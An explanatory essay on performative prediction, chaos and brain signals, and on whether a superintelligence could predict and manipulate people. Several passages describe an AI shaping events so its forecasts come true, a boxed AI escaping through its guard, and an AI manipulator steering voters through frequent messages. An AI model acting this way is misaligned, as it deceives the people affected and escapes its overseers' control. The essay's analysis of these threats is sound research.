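Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections the same year, showed that a public election forecast can be correct even when some voters react to it. The forecaster seems to face the same endless allowances as MacKay's observer, because if he corrects for the voters' reaction, they react to the correction. But a correct forecast must exist if the forecast and the outcome both stay within fixed limits, as vote shares do, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that tiny changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome.

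If a candidate's vote share varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast would come true even after voters react to it. Let f(p) be the share the candidate gets after a forecaster publishes p, with both between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the result can't be below the forecast, so f(p) − p is zero or more. At p = 1 the result can't be above the forecast, so f(p) − p is zero or less. Because f(p) − p is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that p comes true. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. For many quantities at once, such as all the prices in an economy, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

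If a candidate's support equals 0.35 plus 0.3 times the published forecast, publishing 0.45 produces support of 0.485, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 0.485 instead produces 0.4955, and publishing 0.4955 produces about 0.4987. Repeating this brings the forecast closer to 0.50, which is accurate because publishing it produces support of exactly 0.50. The forecaster can also find this number directly by solving p = 0.35 + 0.3p.

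Scriven objected that support in real electorates may change abruptly when a forecast passes 50% and so predicts a candidate's victory instead of her defeat. For example, a candidate might have 54% support but lose 6 percentage points if the published forecast has her winning. Any forecast above 50% would then result in 48%, and any forecast of 50% or less would result in 54%, so no published forecast could be right. If she would lose only 3 points, a forecast of 51% would be right.

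Scriven also pointed out that Simon's forecaster needs to know how the electorate would vote without a forecast and how it responds to one, which voters themselves don't know. A rich opponent could pay for a similar poll, work out the forecast and shift enough votes the other way. For markets, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

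*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that forecasters can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how their predictions affect the data. It counts forecasts as accurate if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities, a standard called outcome indistinguishability. Forecasts can meet this standard without being very informative. For example, someone who says "50%" before every toss of a fair coin would pass such tests without knowing how the coin will land.

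### More than one correct forecast

When people respond strongly to forecasts, several forecasts may each come true if published. This requires that, over part of the range, the result changes by more than one point for each point the forecast changes. Suppose a candidate gets 30% of the vote whenever the published forecast is 40% or lower and 70% whenever it is 60% or higher, and that between those levels each extra point in the forecast adds two points to her result. Forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% would then each come true if published. A forecaster who knows how voters respond can decide who wins by choosing which forecast to publish.

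Anyone who later checked the forecaster's record would find it perfect. A manipulator would not need to lie or know individual voters in detail, but it would have to know the response curve and be the only forecaster people listened to. If the manipulator published 70% and a rival published 30%, voters would have to decide which to believe.

The middle forecast is also unstable. If the forecaster publishes 51% by mistake, the candidate gets 52%. If he keeps replacing his forecast with the latest result, the numbers go to 54%, 58%, 66% and finally 70%. If he starts at 49% instead, the same process takes her down to 30%. Threshold models of crowds, in which each person joins in once enough others have, can have several possible results for the same reason.

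### Performative prediction and performative power

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt put these ideas into the language of machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people are reacting to that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

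PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on one case z. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. It is performatively stable if, given the data it has produced, no other model would fit them better. Publishing 0.50 in the first election example is stable, because the forecaster sees a result of 0.50 and has no reason to change anything.

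Companies often deploy a model, collect new data and retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles at a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast the slope of the error function changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error in the first election example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.3, so each round removes at least 70% of the remaining distance. Retraining may never settle if people react too strongly to the model.

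A stable model need not be optimal. Suppose an AI publishes the probability p that a bank will fail, and depositors' reactions make the true probability 0.125 + 0.75p. Retraining leads to p = 0.5, where the true probability is also 0.5 and the expected Brier score is 0.25. But if the AI announces that the bank is certain to fail, the true probability rises to 0.875 and the expected score improves to 0.125. Announcing that the bank is certain to survive would score equally well. An AI that learned only to get good scores would therefore have a reason to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict, even if it didn't care whether the bank failed.

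Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study this kind of AI, which only makes predictions but can influence the world through them. A stop gradient changes the training procedure so that it treats the outcome as if the prediction had not affected it. The system then no longer gains by influencing events, and its predictions end up at fixed points. In the election with three correct forecasts, however, this would not determine which one the system publishes.

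Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of how far a company could move people in this way, in *Performative Power* (2022). For each person u, let z(u) be the person's data now and z_f(u) the data the person would have if the company switched to algorithm f. The company's performative power is the largest average change it could cause:

P = sup over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

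where n is the number of people, "sup" means the largest value over all the algorithms the company could use, and "dist" is whatever measure of change matters. If no new ranking of videos could change people's daily viewing by more than 12 minutes on average, the company's power over viewing time is 12 minutes. In the authors' model, a monopoly has the most power, personalisation increases it, and competition and outside options reduce it. A superintelligence's power over a society would similarly depend on how many people used it and how easily they could leave, as well as on how well it predicted them. The measure doesn't show whether the company could move people in a direction of its choosing.

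The philosopher Carissa Véliz treats forecasts about people as a source of power in her book *Prophecy* (2026), which covers predictions from ancient oracles to AI. NPR's *The risks of relying on AI to predict human behavior* (2026), a programme featuring her, discusses what happens when predictions start shaping the world they foretell. A bank that refuses a shopkeeper a loan because it predicts she will default never finds out whether she would have repaid it. If she then loses the shop for lack of money, her record looks worse to the next bank. The forecast seems to have come true, though the bank may have understood nothing about her and needed only to control something she wanted.

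### Future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper made a more general argument against predicting a society's future. What people know strongly affects the course of history, as the inventions of the contraceptive pill and the atomic bomb show. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. He applied the argument to calculating machines as well as people, and to societies of predictors working together.

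One reply to Popper is that people can often foresee that a discovery will come, and roughly what it will do, without knowing its content. A carmaker can plan for cheaper batteries without knowing which chemistry will make them cheaper. Another is that his argument concerns a predictor's own future knowledge. A superintelligence that had already worked out the next 20 years of human chemistry could predict much of what human chemists would find. It could not foresee its own later discoveries in the same way, nor those of a rival AI that was ahead of it. But it could reduce the disruption to its forecasts by not publishing what it discovered.

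### Regularities that fade when someone uses them

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour once they expect the policy. His best-known example was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simple version, unemployment equals 5% minus half the gap between actual and expected inflation. If people expect 2% inflation and the government produces 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. Once people expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the government would need 6% inflation to bring it back down to 4%. Even an economist who had measured the original pattern perfectly from decades of earlier data could have been wrong about the policy's effect.

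Lucas's remedy was to predict people's behaviour from things that stay the same when policy changes, such as their preferences and the available technology. A superintelligence might do this much better than economists, but only where people have stable preferences, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets suggest that they sometimes don't. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003) that a policy change small enough to look like normal variation need not alter people's expectations, so the old patterns can still predict its effects. A patient manipulator could try to stay within that range, but that would limit how much it could change at once.

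*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about superintelligence. Trivedi and colleagues call an AI solipsistic if its developers build it as though the world will not react to it. In training, the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s is a fixed P(s′|s, a). After release it becomes P_π(s′|s, a), which also depends on the AI's policy π, because people, institutions and other AI systems learn what the AI tends to do and adjust. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that such an AI undermines itself, because the more aggressively it exploits past patterns, the faster others adapt and the patterns disappear. In an invented scenario, AI booking systems reserve restaurant tables they may not need, and restaurants respond by overbooking. "Full" restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of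 people cannot get dinner.

This argument applies to AI that doesn't anticipate people's reactions, but a superintelligence might anticipate them. It could practise against simulated people who adapt, or adjust its approach as real people respond. Trivedi and colleagues also note that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws, skills and habits take weeks to years to change. A manipulator might therefore complete a short campaign before people adapted to it, but a campaign lasting years would give them time to adapt.

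## Chaos, noise and how far ahead behaviour can be computed

A manipulation campaign may need forecasts of what people will do while it lasts, even if it ends before they adapt. Chaos may limit how far ahead anyone can compute their behaviour, even if people follow fixed laws and never hear the predictions. In a chaotic system small differences grow exponentially, so two situations that nobody could tell apart soon develop very differently. Physicists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Laplace's demon could still predict such a system because it knows the present exactly, but a superintelligence would have to start from measurements that are slightly wrong.

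Weather simulations, for example, are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than historical averages for the same place, as Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). They wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, as part of an investigation into whether chaos limits what a superintelligence could do.

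### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of a chaotic system is wrong by a small amount δ₀. While the error remains small, it grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀e^(t/τ),

where τ is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

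T = τ ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast horizon grows with the natural logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements extend it very slowly. Measuring ten times more precisely adds about 2.3 Lyapunov times, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about 14. If the Lyapunov time is half a second, a millionfold improvement lets the forecaster predict about 7 seconds further ahead. More computing power helps even less once the forecaster can already work out everything its measurements imply.

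### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated the prediction horizon for a simplified game in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly to one side of a disk's centre. If b is the distance by which its line of travel misses the centre, the ball strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Shifting the path sideways by a tiny distance db₀ changes this angle by dθ = db₀/(R cos θ). The ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction changes by twice as much, 2dθ. It then travels at least a distance L to the next disk, by which time the original and shifted paths are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new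 error is

db₁ ≥ (2L/R) db₀ = 5 db₀.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, and 12 bounces multiply it by about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger concluded that a superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at predicting the ball after 8 bounces, but that nothing could predict it beyond 12.

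Heninger justified the atom-sized starting error partly by the uncertainty principle, the quantum rule that fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a steel pinball, this principle alone would allow far greater precision, enough to predict roughly 20 bounces. But the exact limit matters little, because a ball moving at a metre per second would bounce 20 times in about a second.

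### Chaos in nerves, brains and crowds

Whether people have a similar horizon depends on whether their brains are chaotic, and in which respects. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson's research survey for AI Impacts, found evidence of both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at nearly every scale from molecules to societies.

The evidence for chaos is strong in some nerve cells. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre can produce steady, rhythmic or chaotic activity. Experiments have produced similar patterns, although some used stimulation unlike anything in a living squid. One neuron in the spiny lobster works close to the boundary between rhythmic and chaotic firing. Connected neurons from the guinea pig's inferior olive, a part of the brain, were unambiguously chaotic, with errors doubling every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, an error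 grows a millionfold in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

Sense organs can be chaotic too. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people fewer than 9 times a second, each flash produced the same response. Above 9 flashes a second the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that first processes smells was normally chaotic, but it settled into a regular rhythm when the rabbit met a smell it had learned, and each smell had its own rhythm. The rabbit result is weak evidence that chaos makes animals unpredictable, because the activity became regular just when the rabbit had something to recognise, and a manipulator would care most about how people respond to what it shows them.

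Most of the evidence for the brain as a whole comes from the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the head. AI Impacts describes epileptic seizures as clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, a Lyapunov time of about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism* supports this for absence seizures, which cause brief lapses of awareness. Its equations, learned from recordings, closely reproduced the seizures and were chaotic.

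Researchers still disagree about whether the normal EEG is chaotic. One test for chaos is to scramble the order of a recording and check whether this changes some measure of its complexity. *Comparative study of nonlinear properties of EEG signals* (2009) found no such change in healthy people and concluded that their brain activity was random noise, while recordings from epileptic patients behaved differently. *Surrogate Data Method Requires End-Matched Segmentation of Electroencephalographic Signals to Estimate Non-linearity* (2018) called the question open. *Selection of Embedding Dimension and Delay Time in Phase Space Reconstruction* (2021), however, cited many studies that attribute the EEG to chaotic systems. *Extensive Four-Dimensional Chaos in a Mesoscopic Model of the Electroencephalogram* (Dafilis, Frascoli and colleagues, 2015) found chaos across a large range of biologically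 realistic settings, but in a mathematical model of the EEG rather than in recordings.

Chaos involving many variables looks almost exactly like noise. *Failure of Arm Movement Control in Stroke Patients* (2015) studied movement, which is closer than an EEG to what a manipulator would want to predict. It found chaos involving only a few variables in half of the stroke patients' recordings, but not in healthy people's. The healthy people's movements could have been either noise or chaos involving many variables, and AI Impacts argues that either would be a serious obstacle to predicting a brain.

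The half-second figure also comes from seizures, which are an unusual brain state. According to *Automatic detection and prediction of epileptic EEG signals*, a 2025 review, errors grow more slowly during a seizure than before it, because neurons begin to fire together and the brain becomes more orderly. Chaos is therefore easiest to detect during a seizure, though the brain is probably not hardest to predict then. If normal brain activity is chaotic, its Lyapunov time could well be shorter than half a second.

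The evidence for chaos is weakest for societies. AI Impacts cites traffic, whose flow can vary chaotically, though engineers design roads to prevent this. It also cites studies that report chaos in financial markets, but is sceptical of them. Chaos in a market is hard to distinguish from noise, and traders would exploit any pattern until it vanished.

### Whether chaos makes people harder to "hack"

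AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that chaos in the brain probably makes people less "hackable". One way to manipulate someone would be to copy their brain into a computer, try thousands of messages on the copy and send them the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that chaos would make even the best possible copy diverge from the real brain within about a second. A superintelligence would then have to rely on rules of thumb about how people tend to behave, as human manipulators do, and might never become much better at manipulation than they are. AI Impacts says an obvious check would be to see how well the most capable human brainwashers have done, but it had not yet done this.

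The one-second limit comes from taking the Lyapunov time as the whole prediction horizon. With a Lyapunov time of half a second, a copy whose initial error was a millionth of the tolerable error would remain accurate for about 7 seconds. The extra seconds hardly matter to a manipulator that wants to predict how someone will vote next month.

A more serious problem is that two brains can differ in nearly every detail of their activity and still make the same choice. Suppose a manipulator runs 1,000 copies of a woman's brain, each with slightly different starting conditions, and 940 of them accept a certain offer. The manipulator can't tell which copies match her, but it has learned that she will probably accept. Weather forecasters do something similar when they run a simulation many times and report a 70% chance of rain. AI Impacts accepts that statistical predictions like these may be possible,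 but warns that the probabilities themselves could change chaotically. None of the brain studies it cites measured how often the same person, in the same situation, makes a different choice. That rate would be a much better guide to how easy people are to manipulate than the Lyapunov time of their neurons.

The argument also risks ruling out predictions that people already make. They make plans and persuade one another every day, although the brains they must predict are as chaotic as those a superintelligence would face. One reader, commenting on a reposting of Heninger and Johnson's essay, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, objected that ordinary human manipulators already do well without being superintelligent. AI Impacts gives three reasons why people can predict one another despite the chaos. The parts of the brain involved may not be chaotic at the time, the chaos may have stable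 statistics, and a person can imagine being in someone else's position using a brain that works in much the same way. A machine built very differently might lack this last advantage.

### Predictable outcomes from unpredictable details

Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris at noon on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be higher than at noon on a typical day in January. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. The two exceptions they name are systems whose statistics themselves drift unpredictably and systems that can settle into one of several quite different patterns, depending on how they start.

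In the election where forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% could each come true, the result also depends on the starting forecast. As the forecaster revises it, a small difference from 50% grows exponentially, like an error in a chaotic system, until the forecast settles at 30% or 70%. A forecaster who knows only that the starting point is between 55% and 65% can predict the final result exactly, but one who knows that it is between 49.9% and 50.1% can't say who will win. A manipulator could therefore rely on poor measurements when people are far from a tipping point. Close to one, it would need very good measurements, although a tiny push would also be enough to change the result.

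Similarly, two copies of a lifelong party member's brain might be firing in completely different patterns after a few seconds and still both vote for the party a month later. Someone who decides on a whim at the polling station may be harder to predict.

### Control without long forecasts

Feedback control can keep even an unstable system on course. For example, if a robot balancing a 1.3-metre pole upright on its hand does nothing, the pole's lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. A lean of 0.1 degrees becomes 20 degrees in about 1.6 seconds, and the pole falls. If the robot instead measures the lean every tenth of a second and moves its hand to return the lean to 0.1 degrees, the lean grows only to about 0.14 degrees between measurements, and the pole can stay up all day.

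Constant measurement does little to extend the prediction horizon. Each new reading replaces an error that has grown with a small one, which then grows in turn. If the horizon is 7 seconds, a machine that measures a brain at noon can predict it until 12:00:07. If the machine measures again at 12:00:05, it can predict until 12:00:12, but even after a year of measurements it can't predict a full minute ahead. Combining many readings may give a better estimate of the brain's present state, but this adds little time because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Wristbands that monitored bus drivers all day would therefore help a manipulator that adjusted its messages as their moods changed, but would do little for one that had to fix its whole plan a month before the vote.

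According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires correcting errors faster than the Lyapunov time, using corrections of the same kind as the disturbances. For a brain, this could mean adjustments more than once a second, some at the scale of atoms, so AI Impacts concludes that complete control is impossible. But a manipulator that wants someone's vote doesn't need to control every neuron. If opinions about a strike drift over days or weeks, one message a day might be frequent enough. AI Impacts also describes the weather as partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, if somebody adjusts the inputs daily.

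A commenter on a repost of Heninger's essay, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argued that fast control, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but control systems that are fast rather than clever hold it in place. The commenter also objected that Heninger had calculated what happens to a ball when nobody is playing, which doesn't show how many points a player could score. Heninger had noted, though, that professionals mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. Another commenter quoted the writer Gwern as saying that the best players can go for days without losing a ball.

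A manipulator could likewise choose plans that don't depend on anything chaotic. The first commenter's example is a government that can neither predict nor steer a hurricane but can still limit the damage by changing its tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on the coast.

Feedback control also has weaknesses when the system consists of people. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that a chaotic system departs from its intended course once the controller loses contact with it, so a few days in the countryside without a phone might free someone from the influence. The same discussion raised the problem of rival controllers. A union organiser who talks to the drivers every morning can undo the effect of an AI's weekly message despite being far less intelligent. The organiser loses this advantage if the AI also talks to the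 drivers daily.

Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of events and can't be corrected along the way. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its guard's tone of voice in his next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. However intelligent the AI was, it could not compute such a chain in advance, and it would need further contact with the outside world to keep the plan on course.

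### How much extra intelligence helps over long periods

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. They accept that AI may become far better than people at processing information, but they think events far enough in the future are so uncertain that sophisticated methods do no better than simple rules of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They also expect that people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals could compete with an AI pursuing a long-term plan.

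The formula for the prediction horizon supports part of this. If a superintelligence starts with an error a million times smaller than a human team's, its predictions stay accurate for 14 Lyapunov times longer. It has a decisive advantage only during that period, because both predict well before it and both fail after it. For a brain with a Lyapunov time of half a second, the period is 7 seconds. If small errors about the state of a society took a month to grow by a factor of 2.7, the advantage would last 14 months, which is long enough to plan and win an election. AI Impacts gives no Lyapunov time for any society, so nobody can yet use this formula to calculate how long the advantage would last.

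Barak and Edelman's other evidence is how Swedish men scored on tests they took when entering the army. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and economists about 1.0, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees, 0.7 for members of parliament and 0.6 for mayors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. However, voters and company boards also choose leaders for their charm, connections and ambition. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would produce the same figures. It thinks intelligence does help less in chaotic systems, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

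Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about social manipulation. They say anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how little being smarter helps. Yet dog owners and parents often succeed by offering a treat in exchange. This takes some knowledge of what dogs and children like but no detailed prediction, and it works only for someone who has a treat to offer.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits. He notes that for many kinds of forecast, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements, the same relationship that the logarithm in the horizon formula expresses. But he argues that the existence of limits doesn't mean humans are anywhere near them.

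Sotala also cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions in which experts perform well with those in which they perform badly. Weather forecasters perform well, although the weather is the best-known chaotic system. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts, most of whom have to judge what people are like or what they will do, perform badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right, while a parole officer may wait years to learn what became of a prisoner.

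If Shanteau is right, experts predict people poorly partly because they lack practice with quick feedback, and not necessarily because people are unpredictable. An AI that held millions of conversations a day would quickly learn which messages made people reply, click or pay. It could study old records to learn whether released prisoners reoffend, but it would have to wait as long as a parole officer to find out whether its own new methods worked.

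## What brain recordings and body sensors reveal

Replies, clicks and payments show an AI only what people did after they read its message. Sensors on the body or in the brain might give it feedback sooner and detect reactions that people hide or never act on. Harari's version of the claim depends on such sensors. The two main tools for studying the brain from outside are EEG and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). EEG tracks electrical activity millisecond by millisecond but locates its source only roughly. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen and can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but the blood response peaks about five seconds after the event.

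### Brain signals before a decision

In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple hand movement whenever they felt like it. They watched a dot circle a clock face once every 2.5 seconds and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. According to *Volition and the Brain*, a later review of the experiment, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain called the readiness potential began on average 635 milliseconds before the movement, but people felt the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary action before the person is aware of wanting to act.

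To see the readiness potential, Libet averaged many recordings lined up at the moment of movement. He already knew that each one ended in a movement, so he wasn't predicting anything. A forecaster has to look at a single recording and say what will happen next.

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues tried to predict simple choices from brain activity. People in an fMRI scanner watched a stream of letters and pressed a left or right button whenever they chose, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. *Free will debates* describes signals in the frontal and cingulate cortex that, seven to ten seconds before the reported decision, helped predict which button people would press. The predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High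 Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, could partly predict which of two pictures people would choose to imagine, up to 11 seconds before they chose.

An accuracy of 60% is a very small step towards knowing the answer. If both buttons are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one a person will press is one bit. When a forecaster is right with probability *p*, the uncertainty that remains is

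H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For *p* = 0.6 this is 0.97 bits, so the scanner has removed about 3% of the uncertainty.

Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a simple program could predict such button presses from the same person's earlier presses about as well as brain scans could, because people who try to choose freely fall into patterns. Some of the signal Soon's team detected could therefore have been a trace of the previous choice.

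Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman got much better predictions in 2011 from electrodes inside the brain. Their 12 participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had already implanted the electrodes to find where the seizures started. From 256 neurons in an area that helps to prepare movements, the researchers could predict a decision to move with more than 80% accuracy about 0.7 seconds before the person reported making it. At 80% accuracy, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain about an even choice, so this signal removes about nine times as much uncertainty as Soon's. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* adds that neurons on the side of the brain opposite the hand about to move increased their firing more, so the recordings also held information about which hand would move. A manipulator using this method would get less than a second's notice of a finger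 movement, and only from people with electrodes implanted in their brains.

### The readiness potential as accumulated noise

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the early part of the readiness potential is mostly random. In their model, a quantity x that stands for the readiness to move changes from moment to moment as

dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW.

The term I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the person having agreed to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x back down, and c dW is random noise. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, a little below the threshold, and the person would never move. Noise makes x drift up and down until a chance rise carries it across.

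This model explains the slow build-up without any early decision. Suppose a river's level varies at random and sometimes causes a flood. The average level in the hours before each flood will show a smooth rise, since every flood follows a rise. But many similar rises end without a flood, and the average leaves them out. Libet's averages had the same bias, because he kept only the stretches of recording that ended in a movement. *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study of the early readiness potential, notes that the model accounts for both the shape of the signal and how long people wait before they move. On this account, the brain commits to moving much later than Libet supposed, about 150 milliseconds before the movement according to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*.

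If the model is right, the signal gives a forecaster little warning. The leak shrinks any deviation of x at a rate set by k, so a fraction e^(−kt) remains after t seconds. With k at 0.5 per second, 37% of a deviation is left after 2 seconds and less than 1% after 10. Even someone who measured x perfectly would then know almost nothing about a button press ten seconds ahead. Real neural noise fades more slowly than this version of the model assumes, which would lengthen the warning somewhat. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) extends the model to noise that is correlated over time.

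Neuroscientists have not settled whether brain activity before a self-chosen action reflects preparation or random noise. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a dull wait with people who skipped when told to. Brain activity varied less from one occasion to the next before the self-chosen skips, which suggests some consistent preparation. The noise model can reproduce this result only if the noise also shrinks before people act.

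### From button presses to choices that matter

The participants in all these experiments had already decided to take part and press a button. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. Participants also had no reason to prefer one moment or one button to another. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) lists responding to reasons among the features of a voluntary action, along with being conscious, spontaneous and free of an outside trigger. It notes that most brain studies have tested only one feature at a time. Random activity in the brain may well settle a choice when nothing favours either option, but it doesn't follow that it settles choices people make for reasons, such as how a bus driver votes on a strike.

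In a 2019 study, Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of charities. In some rounds the chosen charity could receive $1,000, while in others both charities would receive the same amount regardless of the choice. The readiness potential appeared before choices that didn't affect the donations, but was absent or nearly absent before choices that did. A manipulator therefore couldn't rely on this signal to predict important decisions.

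Other brain signals carry some information about choices with money at stake. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to put money towards 36 documentary films raising funds on Kickstarter. One of the choices, picked at random, would cost the participant part of a $5 endowment. Activity in a few brain regions before each choice predicted it with 57.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Participants' ratings of how much they liked each film, how it made them feel and whether they expected it to succeed predicted the choices with 86.4% accuracy. Adding the brain data to the ratings did not improve the predictions, which were then 85.7% accurate.

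The comparison is biased toward the ratings, because participants gave them after the scan and may have adjusted them to fit what they had just chosen. Even so, a short questionnaire would probably predict whether a particular person will back a film better than a brain scan would, if that person answers honestly.

### How a sensor reading becomes an emotion

Few people will ever give a manipulator a brain scan, but many already wear a watch that measures their pulse. The watch shines light into the skin and times each surge of blood. Other devices pass a tiny current between two electrodes to measure sweat, which increases when the nervous system is aroused. Microphones pick up the pitch, loudness and speed of speech, and cameras track movements of the facial muscles. Phones record where their owners go, how they type and when they put the phone down for the night.

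Software has to infer emotions from the readings, because none of these devices measures them directly. It cuts the readings into short stretches, often a minute or so, and reduces each one to summary figures such as the average heart rate and how much the time between beats varies. A statistical model then assigns a label such as "stressed". To do this, the model needs a set of earlier recordings that somebody has already labelled. Usually the wearers supplied the labels by answering questions on their phones several times a day. Sometimes outside observers judged a face or a voice, or the experimenters assumed that people who watched a sad film were sad.

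A model trained on people's own reports learns to predict what they report, which may differ from what they feel. If drivers who are angry with their employer tell the company's app that they feel fine, the model will learn that an angry driver's pulse means "fine". Honest reports are also inconsistent, since someone who rates her stress at 6 out of 10 might as easily have said 5 or 7. If two ratings of the same moment would correlate at r, even a perfect measure of the underlying feeling could not correlate with a single rating at more than √r, a limit called the noise ceiling. With r = 0.7 the ceiling is about 0.84, and it can be raised by averaging several ratings but not by using better sensors.

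### Whether emotions have a signature

In 2018, Erika Siegel, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues pooled 202 laboratory studies in which researchers induced emotions and measured heart rate, sweating, breathing and similar responses. They were looking for a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion, which would make emotions easier to recognize. Emotions did change the body on average, but the changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses to the same emotion varied a lot between studies. The researchers took this to support Barrett's theory that an emotion such as anger is a varied collection of states, in which the body does whatever the situation calls for. For example, an angry person may shout, go quiet or leave the room, and each needs a different heart rate.

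Other researchers disagree. Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 publications in 2010 and found that bodily responses differed considerably between emotions. Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar argued in 2013 that earlier work had missed patterns across several measures by looking at one at a time. They recorded heart, skin, breathing and stomach activity while people watched films and heard music chosen to produce six emotions. Their classifier identified the right state 58% of the time from these recordings, far above chance, and 88% of the time from the participants' own ratings.

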